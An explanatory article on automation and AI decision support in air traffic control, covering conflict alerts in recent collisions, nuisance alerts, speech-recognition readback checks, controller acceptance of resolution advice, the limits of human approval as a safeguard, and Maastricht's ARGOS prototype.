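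Unlike at Zurich, the alert worked and the controller acted. Long before the alert, about two minutes before the collision, he had told the helicopter's crew about the airliner, which was then 6.5 miles away. The instructor pilot replied that they had it in sight and asked to use visual separation, meaning that the crew would watch the airliner and keep clear of it themselves. The controller agreed. But five airliners were approaching from the south in the dark, and the crew had not received the word "circling", which would have told them that this one would turn towards another runway.

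The conflict alert first went off 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart (NTSB, 2026). *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the Board chairwoman's testimony for Congress (Homendy, 2026), describes what followed. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked the helicopter's crew whether they could see the airliner. Three seconds later he told them to pass behind it. As he spoke, someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds, blocking the words "pass behind that". The instructor again said they had the airliner in sight, and the controller again approved visual separation. He was talking to another aircraft when the two collided.

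So he contacted the helicopter about six seconds after the first alert, although the alert may not have been the reason, since he recalled noticing the conflict while scanning his traffic. Tower controllers can take much longer to notice something unexpected. Homendy cites a study in which expert tower controllers' average times to detect abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds.

He was also doing two controllers' jobs, with 12 aircraft on frequency and 29 radio transmissions in the last two minutes. The investigators found that enough staff were present to split the work, and that combining the positions had reduced his awareness of the traffic.

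The alert did not indicate to the controller how urgent this conflict was. It looked and sounded the same whether a conflict was mild or severe, as Wilson (2026), the NTSB's specialist on controllers' performance, points out in the presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. Alerts were also common at this tower, where helicopters regularly passed close to airliners under visual separation. Wilson proposed two recommendations to the FAA and argued that clearer severity cues would help controllers respond faster.

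A controller who believes he has solved a conflict needs evidence if the solution is failing, and a second reminder that two aircraft are close does not provide it. The software could have shown the predicted miss distance and how quickly it was shrinking, or flagged that the helicopter had not changed course since its crew promised to keep clear. Either would probably have been more useful than repeating the same alarm more loudly.

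An earlier warning would also have helped. The airliner had just turned onto its final approach when it collided with the helicopter, and a straight-line prediction does not account for turns. Software that used the airliner's assigned runway might have predicted the crossing sooner. But it might also have sounded an alert for every helicopter that passed under an approaching airliner, unless it could detect whether the pilots really saw each other.

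TCAS was no substitute because it does not give instructions to climb or descend at heights as low as 278 feet, where the aircraft collided.

### The fire truck at LaGuardia

Airport towers also have alerts for conflicts on the ground. On 22 March 2026, Air Canada Express flight 8646 struck a fire truck while landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport, killing both pilots. The NTSB's *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026) gives only preliminary findings. According to AVweb's *NTSB Prelim*, 39 other people were injured, and one controller was handling two frequencies while the tower dealt with another emergency.

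LaGuardia's surface surveillance system, ASDE-X, is supposed to show controllers where every aircraft and vehicle is and warn of a collision, but it produced no visual or audible alert. According to AVweb's summary of the preliminary report, this was because the rescue vehicles had no transponders, so the system could not track them reliably. In May 2025, ten months earlier, the FAA had urged airports with such systems to fit their vehicles with transponders.

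PBS News reports that the runway entrance lights, which act as stop lights for crossing traffic, stayed on until about three seconds before the collision. They are designed to turn off just before a landing aircraft reaches the crossing. The truck's turret operator heard the controller call "stop, stop, stop" but did not realise that the call was for the truck until it was already on the runway.

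The investigators have not decided whether an alert would have prevented the collision. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports Homendy's view that this question needs more work. It also reports that the truck drove onto the runway less than 20 seconds before impact. An alert based on the truck's position would have used some of those seconds to detect the movement, and the controller would have needed several more to speak. A warning based on clearances could have come earlier, because the controller had cleared the truck to cross a runway on which an aircraft was about to land. To detect that conflict, software would need a record of both clearances, either entered on a screen by controllers or obtained through speech recognition.

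### Nuisance alerts and the "cry wolf" effect

Controllers may stop taking even a working alert seriously if it usually turns out to be unnecessary. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in American en-route centres were nuisance alerts, as were 44% in the facilities that handle traffic around airports. They based the estimates on how long alerts lasted, and on how often and when controllers responded, so an alert that a controller wrongly ignored could have been counted as a nuisance.

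*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports a much higher figure from West Africa. Experts judged 313 of the 315 alerts examined, from one upper-airspace system over 11 months, to be false. That is less than one alert a day, so the interruptions were hardly a burden. But only two alerts were real, so most of the controllers there can never have seen one.

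In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) tested whether such rates make controllers ignore real alerts, using radar tracks from around 497 alerts at five American facilities. For each alert, they determined whether it was true or false, whether an aircraft changed its path, how long that took and whether separation was lost. If false alerts made controllers distrust the system, facilities with more false alerts should have had more missed or slow responses to true ones.

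Of the alerts, 47% were false, but facilities with higher rates of false alerts did not have more missed responses, slower responses or more losses of separation. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers had often acted before the alert went off.

This is good evidence from real traffic, though five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect. It also doesn't show what happens when 99% of alerts are false. The early responses suggest that controllers avoided a "cry wolf" effect because they were already watching the traffic and could quickly check an alert against what they knew. That would be harder with an AI warning about something controllers cannot see for themselves, such as an unusual pattern in an aircraft's speed. It would also become harder if controllers began relying on the software to find conflicts, a form of automation bias.

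Wilson raised desensitisation as a concern in the Washington collision but did not show that it delayed the controller. The controller's quick question to the helicopter's crew suggests that it didn't. The uniform presentation of the alerts is a better-supported and long-standing criticism. Eighteen years before the collision, *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) recommended changing both how alerts are calculated and how they are presented to controllers.

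### Checking readbacks with speech recognition

Many errors that lead to a conflict alert begin on the radio. When a controller gives an instruction, the pilot reads it back and the controller listens for mistakes. A controller might clear a flight to 34,000 feet and hear the pilot read back 35,000. Catching the error then is far better than catching it with a conflict alert, because the aircraft has not yet flown to the wrong altitude.

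Controllers miss some wrong readbacks because nearly all readbacks are right. Homendy notes that people process expected events quickly and with little effort, which makes the occasional deviation easier to overlook. A software readback checker would apply the same check every time. It would convert the instruction and the readback to text, extract the callsign, type of instruction and numbers from each, and warn the controller if they did not match.

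The difficulty is speech recognition. Suppose the software gets each word right 98% of the time, and an instruction and its readback total 20 words. If the errors are independent, it transcribes the whole exchange correctly only 67% of the time. A checker that compared every word would therefore flag about a third of correct readbacks. If the checker compares only the essential words, perhaps eight in total, the software must still get each one right 99.75% of the time to keep false flags to 2%.

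Context can help the software reach that accuracy. The software can accept only the callsigns of aircraft on the frequency and reject a level that makes no sense for the flight. But developers have to be careful about using the controller's instruction to guess what the pilot said. If the controller said "three four zero", the software will be more likely to transcribe a faint "three five zero" as "three four zero" and miss the mistake it is supposed to catch.

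Even an accurate readback checker can produce mostly false alerts when errors are rare. If 100 of 10,000 readbacks are wrong, a checker that catches 90% of the errors finds 90 of them. If it also flags 2% of the 9,900 correct readbacks, it adds 198 false alerts. The controller then gets 288 alerts, of which about 31% are real.

| Correct readbacks wrongly flagged | False alerts | All alerts | Share that are real |
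|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 198 | 288 | 31% |
| 1% | 99 | 189 | 48% |
| 0.5% | about 50 | about 140 | 65% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 100 | 90% |

Catching more of the errors barely changes the proportion of alerts that are real. If the tool caught 99% of errors instead of 90%, 99 of its 297 alerts would be real, or 33%. The proportion depends much more on the rate of false flags and on how common errors are. If only one readback in 1,000 is wrong, a tool that catches 90% of errors gives about 209 alerts, of which 9 are real. This is the base-rate problem, and it applies equally to conflict alerts. Accuracy measured on a test set in which half the readbacks are wrong is a poor guide to how the tool will perform in a control room.

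A tool that gives 198 false alerts in 10,000 readbacks could still be worthwhile. At an assumed 150 readbacks an hour, one controller would take about 67 hours to hear that many and would get an alert roughly every 14 minutes. If asking the pilot to confirm takes eight seconds for each false alert, the false alerts take up 26 minutes of those 67 hours. A false conflict alert can be worse, since the controller must respond at once and may turn an aircraft that was safe.

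The benefit is also smaller than 90 caught errors, because controllers catch many of them unaided. If controllers catch 80 of the 100 errors and the tool catches 90% of the remaining 20, it adds 18. It adds fewer if controllers and the tool tend to miss the same faint or garbled transmissions. A trial should therefore count the errors that the tool caught and the controller missed.

At Überlingen, software that checks pilots' replies could have flagged that the Tupolev's crew did not acknowledge the controller's first instruction to descend. But the crew had obeyed it, so the alert would only have distracted the controller further. Software that monitored both of his frequencies at once might have been more useful if it had picked out the Boeing crew's report of a TCAS descent, though two people speaking at the same time had garbled the beginning of that message.

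At Washington, the helicopter crew's reply to the controller's last instruction did not mention passing behind the airliner. A readback checker might have flagged the omission, but only about ten seconds before the collision. The more important misunderstanding came nearly two minutes earlier, when the crew missed the word "circling". They gave the normal response that they had the traffic in sight, and comparing the words would not have revealed that they might be looking at the wrong aircraft.

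Some instructions can be checked more simply than with speech recognition. Many airliners automatically transmit the level the crew has selected on the autopilot, and software can compare it with the level the controller entered. This catches a pilot who reads back the right level but then selects the wrong one, an error speech recognition cannot detect. The comparison does not cover runway crossings or instructions to pass behind another aircraft, so speech recognition is more useful for those.

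## Advice on resolving conflicts and how controllers respond to it

Unlike a conflict alert, resolution advice proposes a solution, such as a 20-degree left turn for one of the aircraft. It is still decision support (Level 1B on EASA's scale), but the controller has to judge a solution instead of finding one.

### From an alert to a proposed solution

An advisory program typically tries many possible instructions for both aircraft in a conflict. It predicts the path each instruction would produce, discards any that bring an aircraft too close to another, and ranks the rest by extra distance or some other penalty.

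In the conflict-alert example, aircraft A is flying east and B is flying north. Turning B 20 degrees left at once takes it safely behind A, so a program might well propose that. But if a third aircraft, C, is 46 miles north and 12 miles west of B, flying almost due south at the same speed, the turn makes B and C meet nearly head-on in about three minutes. If B had stayed on its old track, C would have passed about 8 miles to the west.

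The program will discard the turn if its data show that C will be at the same level. The data won't show this if C was 2,000 feet lower and the controller has just cleared it by radio to climb but hasn't yet entered the new level in the computer. Before accepting the turn, the controller therefore has to check that it separates A and B, stays clear of other aircraft, and doesn't lead into a storm or a neighbouring sector, and that the program has the latest instructions.

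A controller who already had the advised turn in mind can check the advice almost at a glance. One who was about to descend one of the aircraft has to work through an unfamiliar plan, with perhaps 20 seconds to do it if the advice arrives with the conflict alert. Advice that arrives ten minutes ahead leaves far more time, but the predicted paths are then less certain.

### An American test with twelve controllers

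Resolution advice is much older than the current interest in AI. *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain* (Hah, Willems and colleagues, 2013) traces it to a program that MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, developed in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The FAA added it to a prototype in 1998, but left it out of the version that went to control centres. That version could warn of conflicts and test a controller's solution, but could not suggest one.

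Hah and colleagues tested a newer MITRE program on 12 working controllers, using two simulated high-altitude sectors near Kansas City. In each 50-minute run, traffic rose from 30% to 150% of the FAA's alert threshold for the sector. The controllers worked without advice, with advice for only the assistant controller, or with advice for both members of the team.

The advice changed neither the controllers' workload nor the time and distance that aircraft flew. There were fewer conflict alerts, which suggests the controllers were resolving problems earlier. All 12 controllers called the tool useful, but some found it less so when they were very busy, which is a serious limitation because that is when they most need help. They also said they had received too little training, and workload did fall faster from day to day with the advice than without it. The researchers expected a longer trial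 to show a clear reduction in workload, which is plausible, but they did not run one.

The program sometimes recommended a level reserved for aircraft flying in the opposite direction. Controllers ignored this advice and picked another level, which took extra time. They could spot the mistake easily because every controller knows the rule, so catching it is weak evidence that they would have noticed a recommended turn based on a wrong climb rate.

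### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Researchers have also asked whether controllers would accept advice more readily if it resembled what they would have done themselves, a match called strategic conformance. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports a test of this with 16 professional controllers. The researchers recorded how each controller solved conflicts in a simulator, then replayed some of those solutions disguised as a machine's advice. Controllers accepted matching advice more often than other advice, agreed with it more and responded to it faster.

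Controllers rejected 61 of 256 pieces of advice (23.8%) even though the advice replayed their own solutions, according to *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's page on the follow-up to the MUFASA project.

The same researchers, Westin, Borst and Hilburn, looked for an explanation in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, a study of 14 Swedish controllers, nine trainees and five experienced. The researchers considered three possibilities: that controllers are inconsistent, that they distrust machines, and that the display did not explain the advice well enough. Each controller solved the same conflict four times, hidden among other traffic. Two weeks later, they faced it again with advice based either on their own usual solution or on a colleague's. The trainees used two different displays. The researchers told the experienced controllers that some of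 the advice came from another controller and some from automation.

| Group | Advice accepted | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees, own style | 14 of 18 | Display |
| Trainees, colleague's style | 12 of 18 | Display |
| Experienced controllers, both styles | 19 of 20 | Stated source |

A difference of two acceptances among the trainees could easily be due to chance, and the display did not affect acceptance. The experienced controllers accepted nearly all the advice, so their choices could not show whether they were biased against machines. In questionnaires, they rated the advice as slightly safer when they believed a person had produced it.

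This leaves inconsistency as the most likely explanation. All 14 controllers solved the conflict the same way at least three times out of four, by at least one of four definitions of consistency, which included which aircraft turned and which one passed behind. A controller who departs from their usual solution one time in four would also reject that solution about a quarter of the time when it was suggested, close to the 23.8% in the first experiment. But because the researchers had four definitions to choose from, this explanation is only a reasonable guess.

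The near-total acceptance is more worrying than the rejections. Two of the six people who answered the questionnaire said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, and one explained that there was "no reason to distrust" it. However, the researchers had told everyone that the advice would always resolve the conflict, so accepting it was sensible. Trainees typically took 10 to 13 seconds to respond to advice in a colleague's style. Real controllers would probably need longer, because the trainees had only one flight level to consider and made no radio calls.

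### Personal and transparent advice in MAHALO

MAHALO, a later SESAR project, tested conformance again and also varied how much the display explained. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports usable data from 32 of the 34 controllers recruited in Italy and Sweden. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. The researchers used the recordings to produce advice in each controller's own style and in the group's average style. They used reinforcement learning to produce a third kind of advice, optimised for separation and short paths without regard to the controllers' habits.

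Thirty-six conflicts were too few to train a model of one controller, so the researchers had to construct the personal advice themselves from patterns in each controller's six solutions to the same conflict. A control centre could collect more data, but it would need recordings of similar conflicts. Most of these controllers also varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much.

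Four to six weeks later, the controllers returned to supervise software that handled routine work and proposed a heading for one conflict in each run. They did 18 runs, one for each combination of two conflicts, three styles and three levels of explanation. The simplest display showed the proposed heading as a line. The next added a diagram of the headings and speeds that other traffic blocked, and the fullest also included text giving the distance at which the aircraft would pass each other.

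| Site and conflict | Passing distance in the optimised advice | Advice that controllers agreed with most |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | 6.6 miles | Optimised |
| Italy, B | 7.7 miles | Depended on the explanation |
| Sweden, A | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised, ahead of group |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 miles | Personal and group, ahead of optimised |

Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but their results are mixed. In the first Italian conflict, controllers preferred the optimised advice to the personalised advice. Passing distance may explain controllers' responses better than personalisation does. Controllers whose usual passing distance was closer to that in the optimised advice generally responded to it better. The researchers made perhaps 84 such comparisons, of which about four would look significant by chance alone. Eleven looked significant,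 and ten of those pointed the same way, so the effect is probably real. Letting controllers set their preferred distance might achieve much of what a personal model would, with far less data.

Fuller explanations did not improve controllers' responses overall, and if anything the responses were slightly worse. An explanation that states the passing distance helps controllers see that they would have chosen a different one. In the second Italian conflict, with the fullest explanation, the half of the controllers whose habits were closer to the advice typically left its distance unchanged, while the other half typically changed it by 2.6 miles. Westin and colleagues reasonably argue that an explanation should help people decide whether advice is suitable, even if they then accept less of it.

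Acceptance and agreement do not show that a controller made the right choice. Neither MAHALO nor the earlier conformance experiments included deliberately wrong advice, so they cannot show how often a controller would catch a mistake.

Personal advice also has a safety drawback that acceptance rates don't measure. A program trained on a controller's habits will tend to miss the same problems as the controller, which makes it a weaker check. It could also complicate shift handovers, when the next controller has to understand a plan in somebody else's style. The earlier Swedish paper suggested starting with advice that closely matches the controller, then moving gradually towards better solutions as trust grows. This might work well for acceptance, but the controller would have learned to trust the program while it was imitating familiar solutions, and would then have to judge unfamiliar ones.

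### The JARVIS trials

JARVIS, another SESAR project, includes a digital assistant that learns controllers' preferences but uses them only to rank solutions. ENAC (2025), the French civil aviation university, describes trials with en-route controllers who had more than ten years' experience. They worked simulated traffic over three days under three conditions:

- with TESLA, an Airbus tool that detects conflicts and proposes conflict-free paths;
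- with TESLA and CORA, a program that ranks the proposals using expert judgement;
- with TESLA and a version of CORA that uses AI to rank them according to controllers' preferences.

Comparing the last two conditions would show whether learning adds anything to expert-written rules. The arrangement also limits the harm from learning because, if TESLA's predictions are right, a bad ranking puts an inconvenient solution at the top of the list, not an unsafe one.

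The first full session ran from 24 to 28 March 2025, and ENAC planned another for May. ENAC reported "new insights" into usability, reliability and trust but gave no figures. It promised results by the end of the year, but the project does not appear to have published them. The project's target for the assistant was modest. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists the target as technology readiness level 4 out of 9, which means that the technology works in a laboratory.

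### Trust, attention and skill

Controllers say they check their tools carefully, which would make automation bias less of a concern if they do so in practice. In *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of UK control rooms, one controller recalled a tool that was wrong about at least half of the conflicts it predicted. Users had to get good at "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts to know what was real." *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) found that controllers learn from experience and from colleagues where a tool is likely to be wrong. They compare it with other tools when in doubt, and they are trained never to rely on tools alone.

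These habits are encouraging, but they developed around tools that often make obvious mistakes. Users of a program that makes one mistake in a thousand proposals have little chance to learn where it is weak. Controllers may also check less thoroughly when they are busy than they say they do.

Loss of vigilance is harder to study in a simulator. Hah and colleagues worried that a controller given both conflict detection and resolution advice might become a monitor instead of an active participant. But their 50-minute runs became steadily busier, and every MAHALO run contained a conflict, so neither experiment could show how well a controller monitors a nearly faultless program during a quiet night shift.

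Controllers can lose skill when they accept a program's solutions because they get less practice. A controller who resolves 20 conflicts a shift for 200 shifts a year gets 4,000 chances to practise. If the controller accepts the program's solution in 90% of cases, only 400 are left, though these would tend to be the unusual ones, which are the most instructive.

IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, warns that if tools leave controllers to intervene only rarely, they will lose the skills they need when something unexpected happens. The federation has an interest in keeping controllers in charge, but it also represents the people who would have to take over when the software fails. EASA (2025) found the same fear in a survey of aviation professionals. Respondents rated their acceptance of AI in eight hypothetical uses at an average of 4.4 out of 7, and about two-thirds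 rejected at least one use. *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control Novices in Conflict Detection and Resolution*, by Borst, Visser and colleagues, proposes training as the remedy, so that controllers understand the software's reasoning and keep their own expertise.

All this is evidence that people are concerned about controllers losing skill, but it doesn't establish that they have lost any. To measure any loss, a control centre would have to test the same controllers without the tool, both before they started using it and a year or two later, and compare their results with those of a group that never had it.

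### The case for better tools

Controllers make mistakes too, and a tool that takes over some of their work could prevent more errors than it causes.

DLR, the German Aerospace Center, developed a digital controller called DIRC in a four-year project. DLR says that teams of people and DIRC handled up to 25% more traffic in simulation than the current maximum for a sector, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*. DIRC performs some tasks by itself, so the gain may come more from delegation than from advice. *Realtime validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction* (2026) reports that advice on reducing complex traffic lowered controllers' workload and increased capacity and safety in simulation. Participants also wanted more realistic scenarios and better integration with their other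 tools.

Hah and colleagues, by contrast, found no change in workload, though their controllers were new to the tool. Together, the results make it likely that a well-designed tool can help while it is working, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when it fails. If the software raises a sector's limit from 40 flights an hour to 50, a failure leaves one controller with 25% more traffic than was previously considered safe. Keeping the limit at 40 and using the tool to make those flights easier to handle would leave a margin for failure, but an airline or government paying for the software will usually want the extra capacity.

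### How a better tool can let more errors through

Suppose a program gives 10,000 pieces of advice, of which 100 are wrong. Controllers catch 80 of the errors, and the other 20 reach aircraft as instructions. The developer then improves the program so that it makes only 60 errors in 10,000. Controllers notice how rarely it fails and check it less, so they catch only 24 of the 60. The other 36 reach aircraft, which is 80% more than before, even though the program makes 40% fewer errors.

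| Advice that is wrong | Share of errors that controllers catch | Wrong instructions sent per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 20 |
| 0.6% | 80% | 12 |
| 0.6% | 67% | 20 |
| 0.6% | 40% | 36 |
| 0.2% | None | 20 |

The share of advice that is wrong and goes uncaught is e × (1 − c), where e is the error rate of the advice and c is the share of errors that controllers catch. The improved program lowers this share only if controllers still catch more than two-thirds of its errors. If nobody checked its advice, its error rate would have to fall to 0.2% to match the original program with controllers checking it.

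A fair comparison must also include the controllers' own error rate. If they would choose a wrong instruction 40 times in 10,000 without advice, then even the worse combination, with 36 errors, is a small improvement. Rejecting correct advice reduces the benefit. In the original combination, 9,900 pieces of advice are correct. If controllers reject 24% of them and make a mistake in 0.4% of the replacements, that adds nearly ten errors to the 20.

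These numbers are invented, and the real catch rate is hard to measure. Researchers need roughly 60 wrong pieces of advice to estimate a catch rate of about 80% to within 10 percentage points. If 1% of the advice is wrong, they need 6,000 pieces in total. Making one in ten wrong would reduce that to 600, but controllers would soon learn to expect errors and check more carefully than they would at work, so the trial would overestimate how much protection their checking provides.

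### Whether human approval makes a system safe

In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of the company that makes SMART, answers fears about AI by saying that "the machine never makes a decision." He is talking about traffic managers, who normally have hours to consider a recommendation. But as a general argument for safety, his claim assumes that whoever approves each action will catch the bad ones.

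In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set a more useful standard: oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. A person must be able to recognise when to intervene and have enough control to do it. Otherwise, they warn, oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

The controller therefore needs enough time to reject a proposed resolution and still do something else. In the earlier two-minute example, spending 20 seconds on a proposal before rejecting it and starting again would exceed the controller's 16-second margin.

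The controller also needs information that does not come from the program giving the advice. If the advice and the predicted paths on the screen both rely on the same wrong climb rate, they will match. A pilot's report or the aircraft's climb so far, as shown on radar, would provide a separate check.

Controllers also need authority they can use in practice. Before the Überlingen collision, a controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict but had no authority over the aircraft. Even a controller with formal authority may hesitate to use it if managers treat every rejected proposal as lost efficiency.

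Rejecting advice helps only if the controller can do the job without it. That takes regular practice at resolving conflicts by hand, and a traffic level that one person can handle. At NATS in 2023, staff could enter flight plans by hand, but at less than a tenth of the normal rate.

Even when all these conditions hold, the controller can approve or reject only what the program proposes. If the program misses a conflict, the controller gets no proposal to review. The order of the proposals also matters, because a busy controller may read only the first.

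Approval can still add a lot of protection, and a control centre can check whether it does. Gaube and colleagues recommend supplementing the person who reviews each output with others who look for problems across many outputs. For example, a centre could record how long controllers take to accept advice. If most acceptances come within two seconds, the controllers either had the same solution in mind or are not checking the advice. Including occasional wrong advice in simulator training would help show which is true.

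Another option is to have controllers propose solutions and software check them, as the FAA did when it deployed the tool that only tested controllers' own solutions. If controllers choose 40 wrong instructions in 10,000 and the software catches 90% of them, four get through. Boredom doesn't make the software miss mistakes, and controllers keep practising how to resolve conflicts. But they might choose less carefully if they expect the software to catch their mistakes, and they would still have to think of every solution themselves.

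## ARGOS and the automation of simple traffic at Maastricht

Nearly every tool in the previous section left the final choice to a controller. ARGOS, a prototype at Eurocontrol's Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, is intended to make some of those choices itself. The centre controls about 5,500 flights a day above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-western Germany. According to Eurocontrol's *ARGOS Factsheet*, the system will find the conflict-free solutions, propose the best ones to the controller, and carry out some by itself under certain conditions, such as night traffic. According to an early presentation by the centre, the idea began with the hours between 1 and 3 in the morning.

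Carvell and colleagues report that ARGOS was not in operation in January 2026, and Eurocontrol's factsheet still described it as a future system in August. It was therefore most likely still a prototype at the end of the year.

Maastricht's controllers already use some related tools. De Rooij's doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (2025), reports that since 2020 the menus for entering a new level have shown in colour which levels other traffic occupies. In 2024 the centre added LORD, a display of the headings and levels that will be free of conflicts for the next eight minutes. Both tools leave the decision to the controller. TU Delft (2024) announced that its researchers were also working with Maastricht on software that would let a controller collaborate with a "virtual colleague".

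### Two paths to automation

In *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, Hendrickx, the centre's head of air traffic management development, describes two paths from today's tools to full automation. On the first, computers take over more and more of every task for all flights, until the software makes most decisions and controllers only monitor it. On the second, engineers fully automate a narrow set of simple situations and then widen that set. Maastricht chose the second path to avoid the monitoring stage.

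De Rooij compares the choice to the one carmakers face. Tesla has gradually added functions to cars that still need a driver's supervision, while Waymo's taxis drive themselves but only within certain areas.

The first path lets engineers start with the easiest jobs, such as transferring a flight to the next sector, and lets controllers get used to one function at a time. Nobody has to decide in advance which flights are simple. But a controller who must check the software's solution may have to analyse the traffic again, which can take as long as solving the problem unaided. Every intermediate step also needs its own rules for how the controller and the software divide the work on the same flight.

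On the second path, the controller and the software work in parallel, each making all the decisions for their own flights. The controller keeps practising the whole job, including its hardest parts, which matters because skills fade without practice. De Rooij notes that controllers reported losing skill during the COVID-19 pandemic, when there was little traffic, and had to spend more time in simulators. The main drawback is that the software must be able to do everything a flight requires before it can handle any flights. The two sets of flights also share the same airspace, so the controller and the software cannot work entirely separately.

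The case for the second path is strong, but Maastricht's plan does not stay on it throughout. De Rooij gives the planned levels of ARGOS, which use a different scale from EASA's:

| ARGOS level | What the software does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Controls every flight |
| 1 | Proposes a plan for every flight and sends approved instructions by data link | Approves a plan, rejects it or asks for another |
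| 2 | Plans and carries out everything for its own flights | Controls the other flights and can take any flight back |
| 3 | Plans and carries out everything for all flights, and raises an alert when it reaches its limits | Monitors the flights in question or takes them back |
| 4 | Controls every flight | No controller |

Maastricht plans to use Levels 1 to 3. Level 1 belongs to the first path, and the centre wants to introduce it step by step to test the software and build trust. Only Level 2 divides the traffic between a person and a computer. Level 3 returns the controller to the monitoring role that the second path was supposed to avoid, which can reduce vigilance. Night traffic, the original reason for ARGOS, would probably lead straight to Level 3, because if every flight is simple, the controller has none left to handle.

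### What ARGOS looks for

The software's first requirement is to keep traffic free of conflicts, with a buffer that grows the further ahead it looks. Hendrickx gives the minimum distance as 5 nautical miles now, 6 miles one minute ahead and 8 miles eight minutes ahead. Within those limits, the software tries to send each flight directly to its exit point from the airspace, bring climbing flights to their exit level as soon as possible and start descents as late as possible, which saves fuel. It must also put flights in sequence at the exit, keep them inside the airspace and produce stable solutions.

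The extra mile at one minute allows for errors such as a slow response from the crew. If a crew starts a 20-degree turn 20 seconds late at 480 knots, the aircraft ends up about 0.9 miles from where it should be. The 3 extra miles at eight minutes allow for errors in speed and wind. At that speed, a jet flies 64 miles in eight minutes, so the margin covers a speed error of up to 2.3% in each aircraft, even if the errors bring them directly towards each other.

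Suppose a flight enters at 32,000 feet and has to leave at 36,000. Another aircraft at 35,000 feet will cross its direct route in five minutes, and the software predicts that the two will pass 6.5 miles apart. This exceeds the legal minimum, but if the buffer grows steadily between one and eight minutes, the required separation at five minutes is just over 7 miles. The software therefore rejects an immediate climb to 36,000 feet. It could instead clear the flight to 34,000 feet and continue the climb after the other aircraft has passed.

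The early presentation used smaller buffers, 5.5 miles at one minute and 6.5 at eight. If aircraft cross at random distances from each other, raising the eight-minute buffer to 8 miles adds 23% to the number of pairs that need a solution. Some of these solutions will prove unnecessary. With the same steady growth in the buffer, a predicted passing distance of 7 miles counts as a problem eight minutes ahead but not once the aircraft are less than four and a half minutes away. But waiting for a better prediction makes any correction larger. Moving an aircraft's path one mile sideways takes a turn of about 0.9 degrees eight minutes ahead and 3.6 degrees two minutes ahead.

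Solutions must be stable because the best plan can change every time the radar updates. If turning one aircraft adds 3.0 miles and turning the other adds 3.1, a slight change in the wind can make the second option better. A program that always followed the plan with the least extra distance might turn the first aircraft, turn it back and then turn the second. Designers can prevent this by having the software keep its current plan unless a new one is clearly better or the old one is no longer safe.

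Hendrickx also lists more advanced requirements, such as avoiding active military areas and regions where contrails form, and solving problems that involve several aircraft at once. He limits machine learning to models that predict climb rates and speeds from details such as the aircraft type, airline, airports and temperature. *Keynote Presentation by J Santurbano* describes the core of ARGOS as equations of motion and mentions learned speed profiles only as a possibility.

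Using learning in this way makes it easier for engineers to see why the software chose a particular instruction. But an error in a predicted climb can still cause well-understood rules to produce a wrong instruction. The horizontal buffer offers little protection against this error, because two aircraft may pass directly over each other when the software relies on 1,000 feet of vertical separation.

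### One clearance by data link

In the example, the other aircraft has now passed, so the software can clear the flight from 34,000 to 36,000 feet. It sends the clearance to the cockpit as a text message. The crew reads it, accepts it with a button and selects 36,000 feet on the autopilot panel. The aircraft transmits the selected level to the ground, where the software compares it with the level in the clearance. The next few radar updates should show the aircraft climbing.

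As with spoken instructions, this comparison catches a wrongly selected level but would not catch a bad clearance, because the selected level would match the clearance.

Each type of instruction needs its own check. For a new route, Hendrickx proposes using the predicted path that the aircraft's flight management computer sends to the ground. De Rooij reports that about 130 of Maastricht's 5,500 daily flights had the necessary connection in 2024, with 800 expected in 2026, or about one in seven. For flights without it, the software would have to wait for the radar to show a turn. A further upgrade to the data link would let the software check changes of radio frequency.

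Until the crew answers a message, the software cannot determine whether the aircraft will climb in the next few seconds or stay at its current altitude. It must therefore keep 34,000, 35,000 and 36,000 feet clear of other traffic along the route until this is clear.

Data link also lets a controller and a computer instruct several aircraft at once without talking over each other, and Europe has required it on nearly all flights above 28,500 feet since 2020. But international guidance advises against using it for urgent instructions, since voice is faster and brings an immediate reply. A program that communicates only by data link therefore has to resolve conflicts early. If something goes wrong late, a controller has to take over by radio with little time to act.

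### What makes a decision low-risk

It may seem natural to automate the least dangerous instructions first. The table compares three kinds of instruction, assuming the instruction is wrong and the aircraft is flying at 480 knots.

| Instruction | Consequence of an error | How to reverse it | Time to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to another radio frequency | The aircraft keeps its path, but its controller cannot reach the crew by voice | The crew returns to the old frequency | Until the flight next needs a spoken instruction, often several minutes |
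| Fly a direct route that begins with a 10-degree turn | The aircraft moves 1.4 miles a minute away from its old path | Another turn, which leaves the aircraft a few miles off its old path | About two minutes, if there were 3 miles to spare |
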